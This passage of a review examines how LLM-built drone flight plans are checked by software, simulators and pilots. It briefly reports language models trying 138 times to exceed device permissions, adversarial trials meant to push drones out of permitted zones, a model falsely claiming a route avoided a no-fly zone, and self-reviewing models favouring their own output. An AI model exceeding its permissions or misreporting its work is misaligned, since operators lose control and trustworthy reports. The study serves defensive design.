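Checking individual actions helped more in the Japan task. The plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants allowed to check each action could compare the chosen itinerary with the request, much as a pilot can compare a map marker with the intended destination. They got the right result in only 22% to 23% of cases, but that was still more than the 3% to 6% for participants who couldn't check.

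### Prompts that make reviewers think

Designers can also interrupt reviewers with a question before they accept a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions on 214 people, who reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained one deliberate error each: an incorrect step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the plan carried into the draft.

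Participants first rated whether the plan and draft were ready to use. One group then had to select a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, choosing from a list or writing an answer. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting faulty work as overreliance.

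Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the "what if" question, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so this comparison doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. This suggests that a builder will learn little about whether a readback works by asking pilots whether they like it.

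In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues adjust for differences between tasks and participants and estimate accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question, the reverse of the main finding. They still describe the two analyses as consistent. They may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, since the adjusted figures reverse the order of all four groups and also make the faulty plans look easier to judge than the sound ones. If so, the assumptions question may have helped, but only one of the appendix's two tests of its advantage over no question is significant.

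Separate interviews with 12 people showed how the question could work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI had wrongly assumed it had access to certain information. Five of the 12 concentrated on the draft before the plan. Pilots may also go straight to the map, so the list of assumed values should appear beside it.

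### From writing to flight

Some of the seeded errors resemble parsing errors. A missing step is like the model leaving out the urgency in an instruction, and an irrelevant step is like the model inventing a constraint. Ghosh and colleagues expect questions about assumptions to also help in programming and data analysis, by showing where the AI's inferences differ from what the user wanted. They didn't test this, and flight is less similar to writing than programming and data analysis are.

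The participants worked from a task description that someone else had written, whereas a pilot knows what the request was meant to achieve, which should make a wrong destination easier to spot. But the pilot may read that meaning into a vague line, and accept "before the airport closes" as correct because they already know which airport they meant. Writing also has to be judged for quality, whereas the number of aircraft is either right or wrong. And the online participants weren't responsible for an aircraft, so their error rates can't be used as estimates of pilots' error rates.

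The assumptions would be more reliable in a flight planner, which can take them directly from its own defaults, than in the writing experiment, where GPT-4o generated them by interpreting each step of the plan. The planner could also leave an important assumption blank, such as the priority, so that the pilot has to choose before planning continues. A blank field prevents the pilot from overlooking a default, but the pilot then has to enter a value even when the default would have been right, and may enter the wrong one. A trial of such a readback would therefore have to include sound requests and count how many of them pilots make worse.

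## Errors that software should catch before the pilot reviews a plan

A planner can interpret a request correctly and still produce a flight the aircraft cannot make. The medicine flight could have the right destination, deadline and priority but need more fuel than the tank holds. Checking this takes a division and a comparison, which a program can reliably repeat for every leg. A pilot would have to remember to do it while also judging whether the plan makes sense.

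### What to give software and what to leave to the pilot

Software can check a plan for an error when someone can write down the rule and supply the data it needs. For example, it can check whether a leg crosses closed airspace, but it can't check whether a fire patrol should start with the wood nearest the campsite unless someone has given it data about the campsite.

| What software can check | Data it needs | What the pilot still has to judge |
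|---|---|---|
| Every command exists and has all its values | The autopilot's command list | Whether the command serves the mission |
| Every leg is within range | Tank size, consumption, wind, reserve, fuel for take-off and landing | Whether these figures match the aircraft on the runway |
| The path stays above the terrain and below the aircraft's ceiling | Terrain map, aircraft limits | Whether there is a new crane that the map lacks |
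| No leg enters closed airspace | Current boundaries and clearances | Whether someone has announced a closure only by phone |
| The route includes every accepted stop | The text plan that the pilot accepted | Whether these are the right stops |

*UAVBench* (2025), a collection of flight scenarios written by a language model, uses software to check that each scenario has eight required entries, including the aircraft, the airspace and the mission. The software also checks that all waypoints and landing sites lie within the permitted area and altitudes, and that the aircraft suits the mission, which rules out flying a fixed-wing aircraft underground. A similar rule would stop a planner from giving NeLV's fixed-wing ULTRA a vertical take-off.

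Checking only the format of a command achieves little. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* cites a test on small electronic devices in which language models made 138 attempts to exceed their permissions. Ordinary format checks rejected none of them, while checks that included each device's permitted actions and value ranges rejected all 138. Likewise, an instruction to climb to 30,000 feet can be correctly formatted, so software must compare it with the aircraft's ceiling to detect that it is impossible. The paper's own system, DroneServer, checks commands on a server outside the model's control. No aircraft left the permitted zone in 110 trials designed to make one do so.

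Asking a language model to recall the limits is a poor substitute for having a program look them up. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models on aviation operations, and the best scored 82.7%. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, though in a small, informal quiz at a conference. The benchmark is about business uses such as training material, so it doesn't measure how often models make errors in flight plans. But a program that looks up an airspace boundary avoids recall errors altogether.

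A passed check doesn't relieve the pilot of responsibility. The US business aviation association NBAA (2026) notes that a federal rule, 14 CFR 91.103, requires the pilot in command to use "all available information", including weather, fuel and alternatives. A green tick hides that information. A message such as "Needs 62 of 80 litres" would let the pilot notice that the tank is only half full.

### A fuel limit that forgets take-off and landing

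A check can work as designed and still pass a leg that needs more fuel than the tank holds. Yuan and colleagues set an 876 km limit for NeLV's long-range case by treating the whole 80-litre tank as cruise fuel, at 10.95 km per litre. An 850 km leg therefore passes, although it needs about 88 litres, including 10 for take-off and landing.

The shortfall of nearly 8 litres is enough fuel for more than 80 km of cruising. Subtracting the 10 litres first lowers the limit to 70 × 10.95, or about 766 km. Every leg between 766 and 876 km passes the published check but would need more fuel than the aircraft can carry.

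The 766 km limit holds only if the aircraft flies in still air and lands with an empty tank. Each litre of fuel kept in reserve lowers the limit by about 11 km. A steady headwind of 10 metres per second would reduce the ULTRA's ground speed from 40 to 30 metres per second and the limit to about 575 km, so a validator needs the wind forecast as well as the tank size.

The paper doesn't correct the 876 km limit elsewhere. Its general description of the route planner mentions fuel and range constraints but gives no replacement figure. The tank size is worth checking with the manufacturer, because the paper's description of the aircraft also gives 80 litres as a quantity of cargo. These findings concern only the published description. Yuan and colleagues report planning the relocation from New York to Los Angeles but not flying it, and their software may apply a margin that the paper leaves out.

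### A cruise altitude above the aircraft's ceiling

For the same relocation, Yuan and colleagues assume a cruise altitude of about 30,000 feet (9,100 metres), but they describe the aircraft as operating up to 4,000 metres (about 13,100 feet). The Aviationist's *Windracers Reveal Next Generation ULTRA MK2 Logistics UAV* (2025) also gives a ceiling of 13,000 feet. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict and repeats the 30,000 feet figure when it explains why terrain doesn't matter. A reader can easily miss the problem because one figure is in metres and the other in feet, but a program that converts both to the same unit would catch it.

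The wrong altitude also undermines the other checks. The planner considers restricted airspace only between 15,000 and 40,000 feet, so an aircraft at 13,000 feet would fly through airspace that the planner had not checked. The weather data for long flights come from a pressure level at roughly 34,000 feet, where icing and wind can be very different. The planner also ignores terrain and switches off its check for populated areas because the aircraft is supposed to fly so high. Yet the highest peaks of the Rocky Mountains, which lie between New York and Los Angeles, are above the aircraft's stated ceiling.

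Lowering the altitude at the end of planning would therefore not repair the plan. The safety layer in *PEACE* moves an out-of-range altitude to the nearest limit. Doing that here would change 30,000 feet to 13,000, but the airspace and weather checks would still be for the wrong altitude. When a position lies outside the permitted area, *PEACE* instead aborts the command and reports the failure to its planner, which can try again. A flight planner should handle an impossible altitude the same way and repeat every check that depends on altitude.

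The aircraft's limits also change. Windracers, the manufacturer, now lists a ceiling of 5000 and a range of 2000, presumably in metres and kilometres. Even the higher ceiling is only about 16,400 feet. Software builders should keep a dated record of each aircraft's limits, because a validator that applies the new figures to an older aircraft will approve flights that the aircraft can't complete.

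### When no feasible route exists

If no route satisfies the limits, NeLV's published algorithm outputs a direct route from start to finish. For the relocation, that is a single leg of roughly 3,900 km, more than four times the limit that ruled out the other routes. For the delivery, the direct route skips the pharmacy and the supermarket, so the aircraft could fly it safely and legally but would arrive with nothing to deliver.

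The path planner's published inputs include nothing that marks a route as a fallback, so it receives this one like any other. It can then add waypoints and steer around bad weather, so the pilot sees what looks like a finished plan. Correcting the fuel limit from 876 km to 766 km would make the fallback more likely, because fewer routes would be feasible.

The software should output no route in this case and disable the Plan Path button. It should also tell the pilot which limit caused the failure and how far the routes exceed it. In an invented example, the message might read: "No route found. Every route needs a leg of at least 790 km, and this aircraft's limit is 766 km. Add a refuelling airport or choose another aircraft." Local knowledge may help here, since NeLV's data has no fuel price for 501 of its 2,577 airports, and the pilot may know that one of them sells fuel.

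The message also has to distinguish a proof that no route exists from a search that ran out of time. If time ran out, the pilot can let the search continue before giving up a stop or accepting a smaller reserve. This status should come from the route planner itself, because a language model writing the message from an incomplete report could tell the pilot that planning succeeded. DroneServer's developers reached a similar conclusion after missions failed because models followed unfounded status reports from the software.

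### FRAMe labels invalid plans but doesn't block them

The case for geometric checks is stronger when a language model chooses the waypoints itself. *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces such a planner, called FRAMe. The team designed it for electric aircraft that take off vertically, and made a web version for small drones.

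The pilot provides a map with the start, destination, permitted area and no-fly zones, and a preference such as keeping far from hazards. Once the model has written a route, conventional software checks that:

- every waypoint is inside the permitted area;
- the route connects the right start and destination;
- no leg crosses a no-fly zone.

Next, the o4-mini model checks from a picture whether the route follows the preference. Its instructions are to give the geometric results priority over the picture and to skip the preference if the route is invalid. The pilot can then add optional comments.

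The software must test the legs of a route as well as its waypoints, as one published example shows. An LLM was asked for the shortest route past four no-fly zones and placed a waypoint about a kilometre south of one zone's corner. The model's explanation was that the path "stays clear of all hazardous polygons", but the next leg headed slightly north of east and cut through the zone. All three waypoints were outside the zone, so a test of the waypoints alone would have passed the plan, and a pilot who relied on the explanation would also have accepted it.

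FRAMe's geometric check marked this plan invalid but did not block it. The published algorithm returns the waypoints whether or not the plan passes, even though Tabrizian and colleagues write in their conclusion that the reviewer "gates" validity. The web version connects to ground control software for real drones, so a builder would need to disable export of any plan that fails the check.

Tabrizian and colleagues tested four models as planners around Dallas–Fort Worth, with two, four or seven no-fly zones. The full system also gave the planner earlier valid plans for the same map.

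| Planner | Valid plans, model alone | Valid plans, full system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 55.6% |

Even the best combination produced an invalid plan about once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, did worst by far, which Tabrizian and colleagues attribute to weaker instruction-following. They call the other three "reasoning models", so another cause may be that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning.

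It is unclear how the reviewer raised validity. The published algorithm generates a plan once, before the review, and never sends it back for correction. The memory of earlier plans was also frozen during the test, so the reviewer could have helped only through comments attached to those plans, unless the experiment included a revision step that the algorithm leaves out. The paper does mention "coach-driven revisions" (the coach is the reviewer). A builder who copies the published algorithm may not get the same improvement.

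A plan can also count as "valid" in FRAMe without any check of battery life, other air traffic or whether the aircraft can make the turns, so a plan with NeLV's fuel error would pass. In another example, the software accepted a waypoint at most about 20 metres inside the permitted area, going by the printed coordinates. A sensible check would require a margin and report how much of it remains.

A*, a conventional path-finding algorithm, produced valid plans every time. Its routes passed an average of 1.9 km from the no-fly zones, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 km for the language models working alone. They also used several times as many waypoints. Tabrizian and colleagues present these differences as a reason to use a language model. But a designer could also get wider clearance by enlarging the no-fly zones before running A*, and use the language model only to work out how much clearance the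 pilot wants.

### AeroEval flies the plan in a simulator first

Some errors are hard to find until the aircraft moves. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, examined Python programs that a language model had written for drone missions. The generator, AeroGen, produces a program from a request in words. AeroEval then takes it through these steps:

1. Conventional software looks for syntax errors and calls to commands that don't exist. A language model checks whether the commands come in a sensible order.
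2. The model also compares the program with the request, for instance to see whether a delivery mission includes the return to the depot.
3. A simulator runs the program and records the flight.
4. The model judges whether the recorded flight avoided obstacles, kept to the right altitude and covered the area.
5. If any check fails, AeroGen receives a diagnosis and writes a new program, which starts again at step 1 because a repair can introduce a new error. After 15 programs without success, AeroEval refers the mission to a person.

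With o3-mini as the model, AeroGen's first program succeeded in 17 of 50 runs. With AeroEval, 44 of 50 runs succeeded.

| Mission (10 runs each) | First program succeeded | Succeeded with AeroEval | Programs written per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to three places | 2 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Farm survey | 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Cable inspection | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 | 6 | 12.8 |
| Search for a person and follow them | 5 | 10 | 1.9 |

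Part of the improvement comes from trying again. If every new program had the same chance of success as the first, and a perfect checker stopped at the first good one, 15 attempts would yield about 38 successes in 50. This rough estimate, based on small samples, suggests that knowing when to stop accounts for much of the gain. The diagnoses probably mattered most for the radio towers, where no first program succeeded.

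Code checks and trajectory checks find different errors. Astu and colleagues compared them in a separate test that allowed at most three repairs. With code checks alone, 44% of runs succeeded, compared with 56% with trajectory checks alone and 88% with both. Without the simulator's trajectory checks, delivery programs flew into a building in eight of ten runs, and all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge. Without the code checks, four of ten programs for finding and following a person used invalid commands.

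The 88% success rate is harder to trust. A limit of three repairs allows only four programs per run, yet in the main experiment the deliveries needed six programs on average and the radio towers nearly 13. The paper doesn't explain how the full system achieved the same success rate with so few attempts.

Simulation also takes time. Successful runs ranged from about two minutes for finding and following a person to 2.4 hours for the radio towers. A pilot planning tomorrow's inspection can wait that long, but a rescue team may have to fly with fewer checks and closer supervision.

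### Half of the accepted flights in a small sample were wrong

In these results, "success" means that AeroEval's own checks accepted the program. To test the model that judges the flights, Astu and colleagues compared its verdicts with expert labels on 15 recorded flights, 12 bad and three good. The model accepted all three good flights and three of the bad ones, so half of the flights it accepted were bad.

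That share would be lower in a sample with more good flights. The acceptance rate for bad flights is more useful. The model accepted three of 12, or 25%, although with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%. Repeated attempts increase the risk that a bad program will pass. If each bad program has an independent 25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 76%. The pilot should see the number of attempts, because a program accepted on the twelfth attempt deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first.

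One easily removed cause is that AeroEval has no geometric software for the flights in this test, so the model has to work out whether the drone hit a building from a written description and a list of coordinates. FRAMe's method, which tests each leg against a shape on the map, is better suited to this. AeroEval could then use the model for questions that are harder to write as rules, such as whether the drone switched from searching to following.

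### When the same model writes and judges the plan

AeroEval's default setup uses o3-mini both to write the program and to judge it. A model that misreads "start at the east edge" as the north edge may make the same mistake when it reviews the flight. Astu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Asking o3-mini again is unlikely to help much, because it gave the same verdict all three times on 14 of the 15 recorded flights. At least two of its three wrong acceptances were therefore unanimous, so a majority vote would not have corrected them. Switching to another model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from o3-mini's. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with o3-mini on 13 of the 15 flights (87%), so it must have accepted at least one of the same three bad flights.

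Basing the second check on different evidence is a stronger safeguard. For example, a program that measures where the survey began doesn't depend on how a model understood "east". When only a language model can make the judgement, as with FRAMe's preferences, the pilot should receive its verdict as advice. Tabrizian and colleagues warn that such reviewers can favour their own output, and they left a comparison with human raters to future work.

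### Newer models still need the right facts

o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and newer models do better on drone programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, 21 of 50 programs succeeded on the first attempt, and 47 of 50 succeeded with AeroEval. *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on five similar missions, five times each. Each model succeeded on the first attempt in all 25 of its runs.

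Even with a perfect score in 25 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13%. The result also depends on the test. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AeroGen's first programs succeeded in 92% of runs in this study but 42% in the AeroEval study. The two studies used different test conditions and success criteria, so neither rate is a reliable forecast for another builder's missions.

The newer models also depended heavily on the information they received. With a plain request, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35% of navigation tasks and none of the missions that also required sensing and analysis. In another test on those harder missions, Astu and Simmhan varied the information in the prompt. With only general instructions, command descriptions and examples, the success rate was 8%. Adding facts about the drone, the available computers and image-analysis software, and the surroundings raised it to 100%.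 When they left out only the facts about the surroundings, the rate fell to 60%, and the delivery programs could not reliably avoid obstacles. Astu and Simmhan still recommend pre-flight checks, simulation, a geographical boundary and an emergency stop for real flights.

A simulation can't account for information that nobody has entered. If a crane went up beside the delivery route last week, it may be missing from both the model's description of the area and the simulator's map. The model then plans a path through the crane, the simulated drone flies it without a collision, and the plan passes every check. A pilot who drove past the site that morning could stop the flight, but only if the plan shows where the drone will go and how high. Once the pilot has added the crane to the map, the software should replan the route and repeat all its checks.

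## Whether pilots reject a poor route that the computer recommends

Even a pilot who has seen a new crane may forget about it when the planner presents a finished route. The closest evidence on whether people reject such a route comes from airline flying, and from planners that contained no language model. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms with a computer planner. In one case, the computer recommended a poor route.

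### Three versions of one planner

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each worked with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the weather and the routes, and the other showed fuel, altitude and arrival time for up to four routes. Layton and colleagues randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of the planner, with ten pilots per version:

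- With sketching only, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the fuel, the times and the best altitudes.
- With a route on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With an automatic route, the computer also displayed an alternative as soon as it detected a problem with the original route. It assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no precipitation.

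All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, with access to the same weather maps. The flaw was that the route finder treated the forecast as certain. It counted a route just outside a forecast storm as clear, although a storm can grow or drift.

### Between two storms in Texas

The flaw mattered most in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms up to 43,000 feet high were scattered along the way, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000 feet. With the strictest limits, no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer found a route to the east that passed between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer found a safer route to the west.

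| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic route | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, four compared with one. If the versions made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in this direction would be about 15% by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups. The third case alone is therefore weak evidence, although pilots' choices differed much more clearly between versions in the first case.

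The last column shows that nine of the ten pilots worked out an alternative, so they didn't accept the automatic route without looking at anything else. Several drew the western route but dropped it when they saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third. They had no other plausible route, so they went back to the eastern one without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

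Some pilots who drew the route by hand also chose poor ones. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had built it leg by leg, choosing each point by its distance from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said later that the west was clearly better. Another sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and would have burned 24% more fuel than on the western route.

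### How an early recommendation changes what people see

The first case best shows how the recommendation affected pilots' choices. The flight was from Portland, Oregon, to Northbrook, Illinois, and all 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms. In each of the two groups that could get a computed route, nine of the ten pilots chose it. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose the same route, and six stayed farther from the storm. This difference was statistically significant.

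Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one point on the map, where the sketching pilots had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. To decide, they zoomed in and saw how near the direct leg ran to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north. Most pilots with a computed route viewed it on the national map, where it seemed well clear of the storm, and only two of those 20 showed signs of examining it more closely.

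Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots with a computed route skipped the step at which they would have noticed the risk, rather than weighing the risk and deciding to trust the machine. This isn't quite automation bias, because they never looked closely enough to find the evidence against the route. The same could happen with a drone. A pilot who places each waypoint of a cable inspection has to look at every pylon. If the pilot receives the finished path instead, they can approve it while zoomed out too far to see a 30-metre gap to a mast.

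The researchers also tested 27 airline dispatchers, whose job is closer to a drone pilot's because they plan and follow flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports the dispatcher experiment and describes it as identical to the one with airline pilots except for the participants. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both groups and concludes that a recommendation shown early affects how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. The shares of 10%, 30% and 40% for the Texas case are for the airline pilots only.

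### Where the computer's route was better

In the second case, a flight from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois, the computer helped. The pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but that side had headwinds, while the north had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a computed route, 19 went north.

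Pilots who drew their own routes sometimes wasted fuel, but pilots with a computed route were more likely to accept a dangerous one, though such routes were rare. Layton and colleagues judged every plan in the other three cases acceptable, whichever version the pilot used.

The fourth case shows why pilots' decisions can be hard to score. A single storm was near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Seventeen pilots went north, the shorter way, although the storm was slowly moving in that direction. Ten went south, which took about 2% more fuel and three more minutes but left a wider margin. Three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. A pilot who rejects the computer's northern route here has a different view of the risk, and an evaluator should not count this as a false rejection.

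### When Hamburg closes

Thirty years later, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a way of helping pilots without telling them what to do. They put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, each alone, in a simulated Airbus A320 with a planning tablet. When something went wrong, the pilot had to choose another airport.

Eight pilots used each of the four versions of the tablet. The basic version had a map and a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second version also ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third gave continuous support: it marked possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red from the start of the flight but never recommended an airport. The fourth gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers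 had tuned by hand.

In the last of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tablet recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Its formula ignored traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room because every other flight bound for Hamburg also had to land elsewhere.

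| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone were six times as likely to choose Hanover as those with the basic table. The increase is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.02), but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39 times. The increases in the other two groups were not significant. Three pilots chose Hanover when they had continuous support as well as recommendations, compared with six who had recommendations alone. The added support may have helped, but with only eight pilots in each group, chance could easily produce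 that difference.

The pilots' final choices also make the basic table look slightly better than it was. Seven of its eight users avoided Hanover, but only five did so because of the traffic. The other two hadn't noticed the traffic and chose Berlin because it was closer. If only the pilots who noticed the traffic are counted, the basic table and the combined version did equally well.

Haste doesn't explain the result, because the pilots had no time pressure in this scenario and those with recommendations took about as long as the others. Even after being told what the formula left out, six of eight didn't think of the traffic.

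When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, pilots with any of the tablet's three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the basic table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.07). Several had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. This preparation was less useful when Hamburg closed, because the pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

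### Sound options that pilots turn down

A checkpoint also fails if pilots reject good plans, but pilots in these studies rarely did. In the German study, 16 pilots received recommendations. Before Hamburg closed, all 16 accepted both reasonable ones, Paris for the engine failure and Casablanca for the heart attack. After it closed, seven of the 16 turned down the poor recommendation, Hanover. Their false rejection rate was therefore zero and their catch rate was 44%. The American pilots with the automatic route did somewhat better. Nine of ten accepted the reasonable route in the first case, all ten went the recommended way in the second, and six of ten turned down the poor route in the third.

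These rates come from a few decisions, and the sound recommendations were easy to accept. Seven of the eight pilots with only the basic table also chose Paris, and seven chose Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues had expected pilots to resist Casablanca, because four others had said in a group discussion that they would rather stay in Europe. The researchers might have attributed the near-unanimous choice of Casablanca to blind trust if they had not had the basic table for comparison.

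In both studies, the poor recommendation came after at least two good ones. Zhang and colleagues deliberately put a good one first so that pilots would begin to trust the tablet. This order is realistic because a planner that is usually right builds the same trust in daily use. An evaluator who shows the faulty plan first may therefore measure a higher catch rate than the checkpoint will have in service.

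Pilots rejected sound options that the computer had not recommended. The tablet marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although pilots considered it harmless. One pilot with continuous support said that red never looks good and so looked at Hanover, even though Berlin's runway was fine. Half of the pilots in that group chose Hanover, although their screens never showed a recommendation. In the Texas case, pilots similarly rejected the western route because of its moderate turbulence. In both studies, the display showed a minor fault in the better option but left out a serious problem with the worse one. Adding warnings for every minor fault can therefore push pilots towards a plan whose main fault the software doesn't detect.

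### What experience adds

Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. But all the pilots in that study were experienced, and the other flight study had no beginners either, so experience could still help pilots reject poor recommendations even though these results don't show it.

Knowledge of the particular situation clearly matters. Five of the eight pilots with the basic table thought of the traffic at Hanover unprompted, and several pilots who had flown near Casablanca explained why their colleagues' reluctance to land there was unjustified. A newly certified drone pilot may not know that storms in Texas grow quickly, and then no screen layout will prompt the right question. But even a pilot who knows the relevant fact may fail to use it because of a recommendation. Six professional pilots accepted Hanover,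 although the reason to avoid it was familiar enough that the four pilots in the group discussion raised it themselves.

Outside aviation, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder compared experts and non-experts in *Weasel*, which tested a program that lists the ways an enemy force might position itself. Of the 18 participants from the US Army and Air Force, five had at least six years of service and counted as experts. The experts produced better lists than the other 13 when working by hand. The program raised the non-experts' scores close to the experts' level but did not significantly change the experts' scores.

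In one scenario the program left out every case in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Hayes and colleagues report in one sentence that three participants repeated this omission, and in the next that five did. The five included three experts, so 60% of the experts repeated it, compared with 15% of the others. The numbers are too small to show that experts are more easily misled, but they don't support the idea that expertise protects people. Only one participant made the same omission when working by hand. Even so, average scores in that scenario did not fall. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a single risky route, like the one in the Texas case, may be a more dangerous flaw than an incomplete list.

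### What might change with a language model

Several features of these experiments would also apply to an LLM-assisted planner. Its route can also depend on a forecast that it treats as certain, or leave out a factor such as traffic. A pilot who is given a finished route also doesn't have to look as closely as one who draws it. The pilot's request may also be converted into the same kind of setting that caused the trouble in Texas. For example, if a parser turns "find me a smooth route" into a limit of no turbulence at all, a conventional optimiser could choose the gap between the storms.

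Fluent text could make pilots more likely to accept a poor route. For example, a model might write that the eastern route "avoids all forecast storms". The statement would be true, but it could still mislead a pilot because it would leave out the danger.

Conversation could also help, because a pilot could ask what happens if the storm moves 50 km east without having to find the right menu. The answer is useful only if the software moves the storm and checks the route again, since a language model can produce a confident reply without calculating anything. A model might also generate an unrequested note that Texas storms grow quickly, which the 1994 optimiser could not do. Nobody knows whether such a note would have changed the minds of the four pilots who accepted the automatic route.

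### Sketch first, several routes or one

The experiments give less support than they seem to for having pilots plan before they see the computer's route. In the 1994 experiment, the pilots in the sketching group never saw a computed route. Those who could request one could sketch first, but some requested it almost immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how pilots respond to a poor recommendation after committing to a plan of their own.

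Hayes and colleagues tested planning first. In two of their three methods, participants made their own list before they saw the program's, and in the third they saw the program's first. Four of the five participants who repeated the program's omission had made their own list first. With two thirds of the methods using that order, between three and four would be expected if the order made no difference, so the result is not evidence for or against planning first. In one of the two planning-first methods, participants had to choose either their own list or the program's as a whole, so anyone who preferred the program's list also took its omission.

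There is slight evidence from the German study that thinking independently of the recommendations helps. Of the pilots given only recommendations, the two who still thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. But they chose to do this, and may simply have been more careful people. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it, though they disliked working this way. Pilots may not have time to do this in a drone emergency.

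Layton and colleagues proposed showing several routes instead, but did not test this. The computer would display the best route on each side of a storm, and the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that people might still fix on the routes on offer and miss a better one. Results from the German tablet partly support this warning. It recommended up to three airports, with Hanover first and Düsseldorf third, but not Berlin, and only one of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Düsseldorf. Several options are of little use if the planner ranks them all by a formula with the same omission, since a pilot offered three routes between the same two storms has no real choice.

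Pilots may still choose a poor route when they have two very different options. In the Texas case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic route had worked out routes in more than one direction, but four of the ten still went east. The pilots had no comparison of how each route would fare if the forecast was wrong. Software can calculate this by moving or enlarging the storm and measuring how far it would then be from each route.

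A builder could combine these ideas for flights where a poor route could destroy the aircraft or endanger people. Before the computer's route appears, the pilot marks a rough direction and the areas to avoid, which takes far less time than a full sketch. The software then works out the best route in that direction and the best in another, and shows the fuel, time and margin for both if the weather shifts. In the Oakland case, a pilot who first marked a southern route would see the headwind in the fuel figure and could change sides, and in the Texas case, a pilot drawn to the gap would see it close. No one has tested this combination, and it would waste time on a short flight over well-mapped fields in calm weather, where the possible routes hardly differ and a single recommendation is enough.

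## What to show the pilot at a checkpoint

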